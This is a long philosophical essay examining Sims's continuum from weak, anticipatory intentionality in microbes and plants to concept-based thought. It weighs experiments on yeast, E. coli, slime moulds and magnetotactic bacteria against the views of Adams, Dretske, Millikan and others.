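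He also gives a rule for when an organism has it. Let A and B be two types of environmental state, and suppose that:

1. B regularly follows A.
2. The organism has acquired this correlation, either through evolution or during its own life.
3. The organism now detects an instance of A.

The organism's weak intentional content is then directed at an instance of B that hasn't happened yet. It is directed at B "as a function of" the organism's homeostasis, meaning that the organism's vital needs determine what it does about B. Its behaviour tends to prepare it to use B if B will help it, and to keep it away from B or limit the damage if B will harm it. The time between A and B typically gives the content's future-orientedness, which Sims uses to measure how far along the continuum the content lies.

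The behaviour must also be an investment, meaning that the organism gives up some stability now, usually by using energy, in return for more stability later. Common purslane, a small plant, grows away from neighbours that will compete with it for light. This growth uses energy immediately but benefits the plant only later.

These conditions exclude plain homeostasis, such as sweating, because the response comes only after the deviation. They also exclude reflexes, because the stimulus that causes a reflex is already present. Sims says that intentionality starts with allostasis, as when a runner's heart speeds up before a race.

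Orbiting moons are a test of whether the rule is too generous. A moon slows down towards the farthest point of its orbit and speeds up afterwards, so someone could say that it anticipates that point. Sims replies that Newtonian mechanics explains the slowing, that the moon has not acquired any correlation, and that it has no vital conditions to defend. The mechanical explanation isn't enough to exclude the moon, because chemistry may also explain everything a yeast cell does. The point about vital conditions is more convincing, since nothing is at stake for the moon if it fails to slow down. Sims gives a similar reason for excluding a robot cell that has learned to anticipate events. This part of his account therefore depends on the argument that self-maintenance gives organisms standards of their own.

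He also needs to show that the organism represents B, because he assumes that being about something always involves representing it. On one common view, representations stand in for things that are absent, so an organism needs them only if it has to deal with absent things. Sims imagines two populations of birds, Fasts and Slows. Fasts have learned that Mrs Miller's red coat means breadcrumbs are coming, and they flock around her when she arrives. Slows can't learn colour cues, so they join in only when they see Fasts eating, and they get what is left. If Mrs Miller is the only source of food, Fasts will probably outcompete Slows.

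The birds illustrate well why acting early is an advantage. But an inborn tendency to fly towards red coats would get Fasts their breadcrumbs just as quickly, and it isn't obvious that such a tendency would involve a representation of breadcrumbs. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), deny that the simplest kind of intentionality has any representational content. They could accept that an organism which prepares for B is directed at B, and still reject Sims's description of how it is directed.

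### Yeast and the next sugar

Sims's main example is baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. In a mixture of the sugars glucose and galactose, yeast uses up the glucose first. It needs extra enzymes to digest galactose, and it keeps the genes for them switched off while glucose is plentiful. When the glucose runs out, many strains stop growing for a while because they must first make these enzymes.

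Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, grew 43 strains in equal amounts of the two sugars. The pause lasted from zero to nine hours and averaged 3.2. They then gave a short-pause strain, BC187, and a long-pause strain, YJM978, a gene for a fluorescent protein that the cells make when their galactose genes are active. BC187 began to switch on its galactose genes 3.0 hours before the glucose ran out, and YJM978 began 1.7 hours after.

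Sims says that yeast can prepare up to 3.8 hours before the glucose has gone, but that figure comes from comparing the earliest of 15 strains with YJM978, which starts late. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of up to four hours before exhaustion in their introduction. The direct measurement is 3.0 hours, for the strain BC187.

To find out whether preparing early was an investment, Wang and colleagues grew the two strains together and counted the cells of each.

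| Stage | Growth of BC187 compared with YJM978, in doublings per hour |
|---|---|
| Plenty of both sugars | About the same |
| Glucose low, and only BC187 preparing | 0.17 slower |
| Glucose gone, and YJM978 starting to prepare | 0.38 faster |
| Both strains fully prepared | About the same |

At these rates, BC187 falls 0.17 doublings behind YJM978 for each hour of early preparation. Once the glucose has gone, it makes up that difference in 0.17 / 0.38 hours, or about 27 minutes. If the strains started with equal numbers and someone added more glucose after two hours of preparation, BC187 would be 0.34 doublings behind. It would have about 21% fewer cells than YJM978 and would have gained nothing from preparing.

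The preparation itself slows growth. BC187 grew at 0.62 doublings an hour in a little glucose, but at only 0.51 when galactose was also present. YJM978 grew at 0.67 either way. When the researchers used a chemical to switch on the galactose genes in a laboratory strain, it grew more slowly in glucose but had an advantage when they moved it to galactose. So extra energy at the time doesn't explain why BC187 switches on the genes early.

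This gives Sims a clear case of inaccurate content. Suppose glucose dips slightly in an environment where it is nearly always plentiful. A yeast cell that starts preparing for a shortage is directed at one that won't come, and it grows more slowly as a result. Sims says that at the weak end of the continuum, content is accurate or inaccurate depending on whether it helps the organism adapt.

Wang and colleagues came close to creating such a case by frequently diluting the culture to keep sugar levels constant. With low glucose and plenty of galactose, BC187 kept its galactose genes highly active, even though the glucose was never going to run out. Sims describes the yeast as detecting a fall in glucose, but these results suggest a low level is enough. The rule still fits if A is "low glucose with galactose present" instead of "falling glucose".

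A sceptic could still say that BC187 simply has a leaky switch, since it keeps the galactose genes off less firmly than most strains do while glucose is present. Under Sims's rule, the leak counts as preparation only if the yeast acquired it because low glucose tends to be followed by none. Wang and colleagues don't establish this for BC187, but they cite an experiment showing that selection can produce such leaks. In that experiment, yeast that evolved to switch sugars quickly also ended up with weaker control over the genes for the second sugar, maltose.

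### Warm bacteria and punctual slime moulds

On its way into an animal's gut, *E. coli* meets warmth in the mouth and later a sharp drop in oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, asked whether the bacterium uses the warmth to anticipate the drop. They first simulated evolving cells whose food appeared some time after particular signals. These cells evolved networks of genes and proteins that could produce the food-harvesting protein at the right time, even when food followed either of two signals alone but not both together.

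They then warmed real *E. coli* from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen high, and measured gene activity across the genome. If the bacterium only reacts to oxygen, warming should make little difference to the genes it uses for breathing oxygen. But warming turned these genes down and turned up a set that works better when oxygen is scarce. Across all the genes, the effects of warming and of removing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39, compared with −0.06 for the effects of removing oxygen and of exposing the cells to ultraviolet light.

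The cell's chemistry might instead tie the two responses together, so that no strain could have one without the other. To test this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the natural order by growing the bacteria in conditions where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did, which made shutting down oxygen use the wrong response. In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria were growing over 50% faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. The correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, had fallen from 0.39 to 0.06. Evolution could therefore undo the link, which makes it more likely that the link had evolved because it helped the bacteria.

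Removing oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat, which fits the rule less well because warmth comes first on the way into the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* also uses events that occur together to identify its present surroundings. Some of what looks like prediction may therefore be recognition of a place, in this case the gut. Wang and colleagues mention a cleaner case in domesticated yeast, where stresses typical of early fermentation make the yeast resistant to later ones, but not vice versa.

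It is unclear how common such anticipation is in bacteria. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search through 203 pairs of growth conditions in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, for signs that it used one condition to prepare for the other. Only two pairs passed the statistical test. In the stronger case, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes that they would need for growing on gelatin, but the researchers suspected that the bacterium couldn't tell the two foods apart. A response that looks like anticipation may therefore be a failure to distinguish two conditions. The search could also have missed real cases, because many of these conditions may never follow one another in nature.

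The yeast and the *E. coli* inherited their responses, but the slime mould *Physarum* seems to pick up a pattern within hours. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let slime moulds crawl along narrow lanes in warm, damp air, and made the air cooler and drier for three ten-minute spells at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time. The researchers then left the air warm and damp. When the interval had been an hour, 60% of the slime moulds slowed down at least once when a dry spell would have been due, and 10% did so three times. The effect appeared with every interval tested, from 30 to 90 minutes.

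After this slowing had stopped, a single dry spell brought it back. One dry spell contains no information about an interval, so the slime mould must have retained the interval in some form. But the slowing returned only with the one-hour interval, and Saigusa and colleagues left open whether the slime mould can really recall anything.

Their model treats the slime mould as a large collection of chemical oscillators, each with its own natural rhythm. The dry spells disturb all of them, and those whose rhythm matches the interval between spells synchronise. They stay synchronised for a while after the dry spells stop, and together they slow the slime mould down when the next one would be due. Tuning forks behave a little like this, since a note sets the matching fork ringing and the fork keeps ringing after the note ends. The forks don't anticipate anything, so the mechanism alone can't make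 the slime mould's behaviour intentional. On Sims's account, the difference must be that dry air is bad for slime moulds.

Dryness can harm slime moulds, and it seriously damaged some of the smallest ones. But Saigusa and colleagues didn't test whether slowing down in advance protects them. The experiment is good evidence of memory for an interval, but not of the investment that Sims requires.

### Now or next?

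The closest alternative to weak intentionality is Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representation, a term Lyon applied to signals in bacteria. Millikan named it after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. In her example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail, and the splash means both that a predator is overhead and that other beavers should get away.

Sims distinguishes pushmi-pullyu content, which concerns how the world is now and what to do about it, from weak intentional content, which concerns how the world will be and how to prepare. He thinks this difference is why earlier accounts of simple representation have overlooked anticipation. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the two are very similar, because content at the weak end always leads to behaviour.

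A supporter of Millikan could describe the yeast without mentioning the future: "glucose is low and there is galactose, so make the enzymes". This description predicts exactly the same behaviour as Sims's and differs only about when the cell has made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues held glucose at a constant low level, it was true that glucose was low, but false that it was about to run out. Preparing reduced BC187's growth, so it is natural to say that something had gone wrong, and Sims's description identifies the mistake as the false prediction. On the pushmi-pullyu description, the cell was right about the facts but gave itself a bad instruction.

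However, to explain why the instruction was bad, Millikan's supporter would have to say that low glucose usually leads to no glucose, but didn't this time. Either way, the explanation refers to the future. This supports Sims's view that accounts of simple organisms should allow for anticipation, but it doesn't show that the cell represents the future. Similarly, an engineer may fit a car with winter tyres in October because snow is coming, but nothing in the tyres represents snow.

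### Towards beliefs and plans

Strong intentionality, at the other end of the continuum, is the aboutness of mental states such as beliefs and desires. Sims describes several changes from weak to strong intentionality.

The first is generalisation. An organism at the weak end depends on particular cues, but one further along can treat A′ as a sign of B because A′ resembles A. Sims means that this organism can compare the properties of the things it perceives because it has access to its own mental states, not just that its senses respond to A and A′ in the same way, as a smoke alarm may respond to both smoke and steam. The organism can also check a new belief against its existing ones, and at the far end it can have beliefs about beliefs, for example that one of them is false.

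Content also becomes less dependent on what is happening at the time. Yeast needs low glucose to trigger its response, whereas a student can imagine living nearer to the university, work out how much travelling it would save, and then look for a flat. The student starts with a desired B and looks for an A that would bring it about, rather than starting with A and preparing for B.

Unlike weak content, thoughts of this kind needn't lead to any action. In Sims's example, someone in Edinburgh believes that black widow spiders are poisonous. There are no wild black widows in Scotland, so the belief doesn't affect what the person does there, but it could be useful on a trip to Los Angeles.

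Finally, people can have aims that are no longer connected to their own survival. A farmer who sows in spring to avoid hunger in winter is still providing for their own vital needs, but people also plan for what should happen after their deaths. The standards that apply to a self-maintaining cell don't directly determine what would count as success for such a plan, because the planner will no longer be maintaining anything. Sims accepts that these aims needn't affect the planner's homeostasis, but he thinks they grew out of abilities that did.

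To explain why those abilities grew, Sims draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In an "informationally transparent" environment, each cue goes with one resource, so a simple rule linking cue to response works well. In a "translucent" one, the same cue can mean several things and the same thing can produce several cues, partly because predators, prey and competitors hide or mislead. An organism there can benefit from thinking about causes without acting on them straight away. In a transparent environment, such thinking would be slow and wasteful, so Sims doesn't regard yeast's inability to plan as a failing.

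### Is a longer horizon more complex?

Sims associates future-orientedness over minutes and hours with simpler organisms, and over months and years with mental states. But plants prepare for events months away. Many trees form winter buds as the days shorten, well before the first hard frost. The shorter days are A, the frost is B, and the tree gives up late-season growth to prepare for B. This is far more future-oriented than anything yeast does.

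It is also more advanced than the behaviour of the rats that became ill after eating sugar pellets. Their lever produced a pellet within moments, so they were looking only a very short way ahead. Yet they had to combine two things they had learned separately, one about the lever and one about the pellets, whereas the tree doesn't have to combine anything.

Seeds and bacterial spores are less straightforward counterexamples. A spore can survive for years, but the measure is the time from the cue to the expected event, which is starvation and may be only hours away. Lyon describes how *Myxococcus* begins building its fruiting bodies when nutrients merely drop and stops if they increase again. A plant that stocks its seeds with food in summer for growth next spring has a horizon of many months. But the seeds benefit, and the parent may be dead by then, so, like the salmon's spawning, this doesn't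 fit a rule based on the individual's own homeostasis. The tree's buds are a better counterexample because the tree that makes them also benefits from them.

Sims links distance with complexity because he thinks that organisms contain internal models of their surroundings, and that a model needs more levels of control to reach further into the future. The higher levels are further from the senses and work more slowly, so they also depend less on the present stimulus. This could explain how planning and offline thought developed together in animals with brains.

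It doesn't hold for all organisms, however. Some cyanobacteria, which are single cells that live by photosynthesis, prepare for darkness every day. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes how, just before nightfall, they increase the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen, because oxygen from photosynthesis interferes with it. A cluster of three genes runs the daily clock in one well-studied species. Looking far ahead is difficult only when a lot can change in the meantime, and night follows day so reliably that a cell can prepare for it with a clock and no model of anything in between.

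Distance alone therefore seems a poor measure of complexity. A better measure might be how many different futures an organism can prepare for and how readily it can change its preparations. A farmer who hears that frost will come early can start harvesting that afternoon, whereas a tree has to wait for its cue. Sims would probably accept some of this, since he calls future-orientedness a heuristic and says that a complete account would need other measures, including the format of representations and whether they can combine. But he leaves these measures out of the continuum, even though they are what distinguishes the farmer from the tree.

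### Whose prediction is it?

In the experiment that reversed the order of warmth and oxygen, mutants with a weaker link between the two left more descendants. Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this associative learning, but the learning occurred in the population, not in any individual bacterium. Sims allows correlations to come from evolution as well as from individual learning, and in *Many Paths to Anticipatory Behavior* (2022) he distinguishes four ways of acquiring anticipatory models, including mutation and associative learning.

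There is some reason to treat inherited content as the individual's own. Each warmed cell detects the warmth, changes the activity of its own genes and is worse off if the oxygen doesn't fall. A person's wariness of heights is likewise their own, even though some of it is probably inherited.

But inheritance affects what the content could be. If the cell described earlier, which forms by chance as an exact copy of a modern bacterium, is warmed, it will shut down its oxygen genes like any other *E. coli*. It has no ancestors that passed through guts and has learned nothing, so by Sims's rule it has not acquired the correlation between warming and a fall in oxygen, and is not directed at that fall. A fall in oxygen would still matter to it as it does to other *E. coli*. Sims's account therefore takes the standard of success from the organism's present organisation and the target from its history.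 This combination is reasonable and resembles the combined account of the salmon, but it means that self-maintenance doesn't produce intentionality by itself.

Inherited rules are also hard for the individual to correct. *Polymorphisms in the yeast galactose sensor underlie a natural continuum* reports that swapping one version of a single gene, *GAL3*, for another changes how long yeast pauses between sugars. A strain's trade-off between growth now and growth later therefore depends partly on which version it inherited, and the individual cell hardly sets this trade-off itself. In another yeast study, *Population Diversification in a Yeast Metabolic Program Promotes Anticipation of Environmental Shifts*, some cells prepared hours before the glucose ran out, while others waited until it had gone. A population with both kinds of cell is protected whether or not the glucose runs out, so prudence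 can be attributed to the population at least as well as to the cell.

The slime mould's predictions are more plausibly its own than those of *E. coli*. Regular changes every 30 to 90 minutes are uncommon in nature, so it is unlikely to have inherited the interval, and it stops slowing down after a few expected dry spells fail to arrive. Dennett drew a similar distinction in his "tower" of creatures, which *Towers and Trees* (2025) summarises. Darwinian creatures adapt only by mutation and selection, Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, and Popperian creatures can test an action internally before trying it. The slime mould isn't clearly Skinnerian, since it learned a rhythm and not the results of its actions, but it does adapt within its lifetime. Future-orientedness doesn't capture this difference, because both organisms look ahead by roughly an hour or less.

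### From longer horizons to concepts

Sims denies that there is a sharp boundary between weak and strong intentionality. He accepts that conceptual content differs from nonconceptual content, and suggests that it may be a more recent format that evolved on the same foundation. These claims are compatible, because two things can differ without a sharp boundary between them, as day and night do. But day and night differ in the amount of light, which decreases gradually from one to the other. To explain concepts in the same way, the continuum would need to be based on some property that turns into concepts as it increases.

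A longer time horizon doesn't seem to be what makes intentionality stronger. If yeast prepared three months ahead instead of three hours, it still couldn't think about galactose in the absence of sugar, or consider whether the glucose might last. Concepts can also recombine. Someone who believes that black widows are poisonous and that oysters are edible can wonder whether oysters are ever poisonous, and this ability doesn't depend on how far ahead they think.

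The continuum explains planning better. An organism that prepares for far-off events in an unpredictable world will often have to consider several possibilities, which is easier if it can think about them without acting on them. This is a plausible reason for selection to favour offline thought once organisms had begun to anticipate. It does not explain how a nervous system came to produce thoughts whose parts can be recombined, which is much of what people want to know about the origin of concepts.

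Sims says that content is future-oriented all along the continuum, including at the strong end, but some human thoughts don't seem to be about the future. A belief about dinosaurs is about animals that died out 66 million years ago. It may be useful on a visit to a museum next year, in the same way as the belief about black widows in Los Angeles, but its future use doesn't change what it is about.

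## Is directedness without concepts really intentionality?

Yeast has no concept of sugar, and for Fred Adams this is enough to deny that it has intentionality. His argument in *Cognition Wars* (2018), which Sims quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognition requires internal states with conceptual content, which mean something about the world and can be true or false.
2. Bacteria and plants have no such states. They pick up sensory information, which triggers hardwired responses.
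3. So bacteria and plants don't have cognition, and biologists who say they do have changed the subject.

Adams accepts that bacteria and plants use information to control their behaviour. But he compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when a sensor detects something in the way. Information controls the door too, but nobody supposes that the door thinks.

### Feeling heat and thinking about heat

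Adams illustrates conceptual content with an example. Someone who feels a room getting warmer also senses a rise in the average energy of the air's moving molecules, even if she has never heard of molecules, because the warming consists of that rise. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Thoughts about the same event can therefore differ in meaning, and Adams holds that sensory information never reaches this level of meaning.

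He builds on the work of Fred Dretske, who made a similar distinction in *Knowledge and the flow of information* (1983) between seeing a duck and recognising it as a duck. The senses deliver information about the duck in one form, and a further, conceptual stage selects from it.

Even simple instruments make some distinctions of this kind. A compass indicates north but doesn't indicate polar bears, even if that is where they live. *Dretske's Compass*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains how Dretske used this sort of point to argue that a compass has intentionality of its own. But polar bears could move south, whereas air can't get warmer without its molecules speeding up, so no instrument or bacterium could detect one without the other. A person can still believe one and not the other, so Adams has found a real difference between thinking and sensing.

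It is less clear that cognition begins at this difference. Someone could agree that thoughts make finer distinctions than sensations and still count both as cognitive. Adams needs a further reason to draw the boundary there, and he looks for it in what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition".

### What cognitive scientists study

Sims replies that cognitive scientists study a great deal that involves no concepts. A baseball outfielder, for instance, can catch a high ball without working out where it will land, by running so that the ball stays steady in their field of view. Sims also mentions blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they can't see.

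Adams could answer that cognitive science covers more than cognition. Sims points out that the practice of cognitive scientists would then no longer support Adams's definition. Adams would have to say which part of their work is about cognition, and if he picked the part that deals with concepts, he would be arguing in a circle.

The point about circularity succeeds, and scientific practice can't support Adams's case, but it doesn't give Sims much support either. Linguists study the larynx, but that doesn't make it a kind of language. According to *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, there is general agreement that perception, memory and motor control are topics for cognitive science, but no agreement about what cognition is. A list of research topics therefore doesn't settle whether following a ball with one's eyes is an example of intentionality or only something that intentional creatures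 do. The outfielder also wants to catch the ball, and presumably has the concept of a catch. Adams could say that the running is cognitive because it serves this aim, which has no equivalent in a plant.

Newborn babies pose a problem for the view that only creatures with concepts can have states with content. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* describes the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's argument that, if this view were true, we couldn't explain how babies acquire concepts by building on simpler content they start with. The same problem arises for evolution, since animals with concepts must have had ancestors without them. This is a good reason to think that some content comes before concepts, but it doesn't show that bacteria have such content.

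### How hardwired are plants?

The philosophers Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, agree with Adams that hardwired reflexes are of no interest to cognitive science. They deny that plants have nothing else, and give many examples:

- Thale cress roots normally grow downwards. In a bottle with a salty layer at the bottom, they curved back up before they reached it.
- Researchers divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. When the steady supply was enough to live on, the plants grew more roots there. When it wasn't, they grew more in the variable pot, which at least offered a chance.
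- Creeping cinquefoil grows taller if it can outgrow its neighbours. If they are tall and dense, it makes larger leaves, and if they are tall but sparse, it spreads sideways.

Plants combine cues, which a garage door with one sensor does not do. But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo admit that plants may do this in quite simple ways, for example by letting salt override gravity once there is enough salt, and a garage door with two sensors could combine its inputs in the same way.

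Their evidence about learning is more damaging to Adams, who had claimed that what botanists call learning in plants is mutation over generations. Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas, which fold their leaves when disturbed, from 15 centimetres. The plants had stopped folding by the end of the first 60 drops. Those in dim light, which are harmed more by the light they lose when folded, stopped sooner. The change occurred within each plant's lifetime and lasted up to 28 days.

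Gagliano's team also reported that peas can learn by association. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, with a fan that signalled which arm the light would come from. When they tested the seedlings with the fan alone, 62% of those trained with fan and light on the same side grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with them on opposite sides grew away from it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo said the experiment needed repeating. Kasey Markel repeated it in 2020 with more plants and found no such effect.

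Adams agrees that anticipating events sounds like a cognitive ability. One kind of mallow turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keeps doing so for several days without sun. Adams doubts that this is the right sort of anticipation, because the mallow presumably has no representation of the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he confuses *whether* the plant anticipates sunrise with *how* it does so, and that he assumes theories of cognition without representations are wrong.

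Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are right to separate the two questions, but Adams's claim was about how the mallow turns its leaves. A timer could also turn them, so behaviour alone, however clever, would not show that the plant has concepts. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo prefer to define cognition as the flexible, adaptive behaviour of an organism that maintains itself. That definition assumes as much in their favour as Adams's does in his. Their evidence makes it hard to call all plant behaviour hardwired, but it has no bearing on whether plants have concepts.

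### The magnetic bacteria

Adams requires states that are conceptual and that can be true or false. These requirements are separate, and something without concepts might still be able to make a mistake. Dretske looked for the simplest example of a mistake in nature, and in 1986 he thought he might have found it in bacteria that contain tiny magnets.

The magnets, called magnetosomes, turn the cell like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes down into the ground, so a cell that follows it north also swims downwards, away from oxygen that would harm it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the cell may swim up to its death. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what the state of its magnets is about:

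| What the state is about | Is the cell mistaken? |
|---|---|
| The direction of the magnetic field | No, it is following the field correctly. |
| Water without oxygen | Yes, there is none in that direction. |
| Nothing | No, it comes to harm without being wrong about anything. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why Dretske found it hard to choose. He began with indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under the usual background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Indication can't be wrong, because if C doesn't hold, R doesn't indicate it. So Dretske proposed that a representation is a state whose *function* is to indicate something, since a state can fail to perform its function. But the magnets indicate oxygen-free water by indicating north. If natural selection favoured them for indicating one,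 it also favoured them for indicating the other, so we can describe their function either way.

A second sensor wouldn't help, because if the cell could also find deep water by detecting darkness, its state might have the function of indicating "north or dark". Dretske's 1986 solution was to require that a creature can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, so that no fixed list of signs could be what its state is about. This rules out the bacterium, but it also seems to rule out mistakes by senses an animal is born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

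### Does survival settle it?

Millikan asks instead what the user of a signal needs in order to benefit from it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses help the monkeys survive when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, so the calls are about those predators. Similarly, following the magnets helped a bacterium's ancestors only when it took them to water with little oxygen, so on this account the state is about the water, not north, and the cell near the bar magnet is mistaken.

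Survival therefore gives us a reason to reject "north", but it doesn't help us choose between "water without oxygen" and "a safe place", because the bacterium's ancestors found both together. Philosophers have the same trouble with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. The frog's signal might be about flies, small dark things or, as Millikan's theory implies, frog food. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing theory solves this problem and offers his own. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman suggests accepting that some content really is indefinite. He compares it to the vagueness of "bald", which has a meaning even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else.

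Bergman's suggestion seems reasonable for frogs and bacteria, but it won't satisfy Adams. Anything that helps an organism by being warm also helps it by having fast-moving molecules, so facts about survival can never distinguish the two properties, though a person's thoughts can. Those facts may explain how an organism's states can be wrong, but not how it could have concepts.

More recent biology makes the example itself less convincing. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) studied *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, which has magnets but navigates mainly by sensing oxygen. The cells gather where the water contains 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 at the surface, so they don't quite seek "oxygen-free water". In narrow glass tubes, mutants without magnets gathered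 in a similar band at a similar speed. According to *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, the magnets keep a cell swimming along a line, while mainly chemical conditions determine which way it goes. In some species, reversing the magnetic field doesn't change where the cells settle.

The magnets can still mislead *M. gryphiswaldense*. Weigel and Pfeiffer grew some cells in a magnetic field like the northern hemisphere's and others in one like the southern hemisphere's. Cells tested in the opposite field formed a band 70 to 75% fainter at its peak than that of cells tested in the field they grew in, which suggests that far fewer had found the right place.

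If anything in this bacterium is about oxygen, the oxygen sensor is a better candidate than the magnets, which mainly constrain the direction in which the cell swims. The sensor responds to what matters to the cell, so the gap between signal and benefit is smaller. Dretske's puzzle remains for organisms that depend on an indirect sign, as *E. coli* does when it swims towards a chemical it can't use.

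### Directed but not representing

Schlicht thinks that Dretske's bacteria are directed at oxygen-free water but need not represent it, especially since their internal magnets leave them so little flexibility. Hutto and Myin, more radically, hold that even perception and some forms of memory and imagination are directed at things without having any content, and that content appears only with language and shared culture. Schlicht wants to keep representations for creatures with a brain or something that does a similar job.

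Sims can't accept either position as it stands. He assumes that all aboutness is representation, so he must say that yeast directed at a coming shortage of glucose represents that shortage. He then faces the same question as Dretske, which is whether the yeast's state is about the end of the glucose, starvation, or a time to eat galactose.

Schlicht says that we have to answer such questions only if we equate intentionality with representation. This seems too quick, since we can still ask what a bacterium is directed *at*. But the question is less troublesome if directedness comes from need. A deer that needs water needs H₂O, and there is no further fact about which of the two it needs. Adams's heat example is a problem only for someone who says that bacteria have thoughts as well as needs.

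Schlicht has more trouble explaining how an organism can be directed at something that doesn't exist. The bacterium near the bar magnet could still be directed at the mud below while swimming away from it, just as someone on the wrong train can still be trying to get home. But when yeast prepares for a shortage that never comes, there is no shortage for it to be directed at. Such cases are the strongest support for Sims's view that something in the cell must stand in for what is absent.

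Even so, something can fail without being wrong. A heart that beats too weakly fails by the body's standards without getting anything wrong. The yeast's wasted effort could be a failure of this kind. Sims counts it as an inaccuracy because it doesn't help the yeast to adapt. The philosopher Tyler Burge denies that accuracy and survival are linked in this way. A rabbit that runs from every rustle is usually wrong that there is a fox, but running may help it live longer. Following Burge, Roberto Horácio de Sá Pereira complains that applying the idea of representational content to bacteria trivialises the idea.

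For yeast and bacteria, Schlicht's position seems better supported than Sims's because it explains what these organisms do, and how they fail, with fewer assumptions. But it raises a problem for the continuum Sims describes, in which representation is a single property that grows more complex from yeast to humans. If yeast has no representations, they must begin somewhere between yeast and humans, and Sims needs to explain how.

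Whether to call directedness without representation "intentionality" is partly a choice of words. Like human intentionality, this directedness picks out particular things that matter to the organism, and it can miss them. But it lacks the fine distinctions that Adams asks for.

### Is it all a metaphor?

Adams suspects that biologists say plants "decide" and "learn" because they have no better words. He thinks they are taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. He considers this harmless as a metaphor but not as a literal claim.

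Carrie Figdor defends the literal reading. Sims cites her argument that nobody has given a reason for treating these words as mere metaphors that doesn't beg the question. A critic who calls "the root decides" a metaphor only because roots can't decide things has assumed the conclusion.

This is a fair point about what biologists mean, but a literal statement can be false, as when people called whales fish. It can also be true without contradicting Adams. If a botanist uses "memory" in Lyon's broad sense, mimosas literally have it, and Adams can reply that this is what he meant by changing the subject. To disagree with him, the botanist has to say that mimosas have memory in the same sense as people do, or that Adams's sense is too narrow.

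Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*, treats plant cognition as a conjecture. Researchers who take it seriously compare plants with clear cases of cognition, and can discover similarities they would otherwise have missed, even if they decide that plants aren't cognitive. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, likewise suggests that looking at plants in this way may be useful mainly for guiding research into particular abilities and their causes.

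This is a good answer to the charge that literal talk does harm, provided researchers are willing to give up the conjecture if it fails. Markel's experiment tested such a conjecture. Checking whether peas learn by association would have had little point if "learn" had been only a figure of speech.

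## Is every living thing cognitive?

Adams restricts cognition to creatures with concepts, which excludes bacteria, plants and probably many animals. Some biogenic theorists hold instead that anything alive must be cognitive. Critics object that "cognitive" then means no more than "alive", so a biologist who already knows that a bacterium is alive learns nothing more by calling it cognitive.

Some people who start from biology also raise this objection, including van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*. They quote the remark that "seeing cognition everywhere is virtually equivalent to seeing it nowhere in particular". They argue that a theory of cognition should help us distinguish a rabbit from a carrot. A theory that equates cognition with life can't do this, and only replaces the problem of explaining cognition with the problem of explaining life.

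Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims see a similar problem for the history of cognition. If all organisms, past and present, are cognitive by stipulation, then cognition began with life, and everything since, including the origin of nervous systems, has been an elaboration of it.

### Identity and continuity

The objection is strongest against the identity thesis, that living and cognising are the same process. Maturana and Varela came close to this when they wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition". Their reasons were that an organism responds appropriately to changes in its surroundings by continually remaking itself, and that it keeps the same organisation while it does so. But healing a cut also fits this description, and few people would call that cognition. Bechtel and Bich object that the thesis covers every interaction between an organism and its environment, so it can't distinguish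 cognition from mere cause and effect.

Other claims about life and mind are weaker, and Oest shows that they answer two different questions: whether life and mind occur in the same things, and whether they have the same properties. In a stock example from philosophy, every animal with a heart might also have kidneys, but hearts and kidneys would still be different organs.

Lyon and Cheng claim that all life engages in cognition. This doesn't commit them to saying that everything an organism does is cognitive, because Lyon's definition covers only the mechanisms an organism uses to process information. On her view, "cognitive" and "alive" apply to the same organisms but mean different things.

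Godfrey-Smith used the term "strong continuity" for the idea that the properties of mind are an enriched version of the properties of living organisation. This could be true even if most organisms had no mind, because their properties might not be rich enough. Oest points out that nobody has explained what enrichment is. Without an explanation, strong continuity is hard to test, since almost any difference between a bacterium and a person could count as enrichment.

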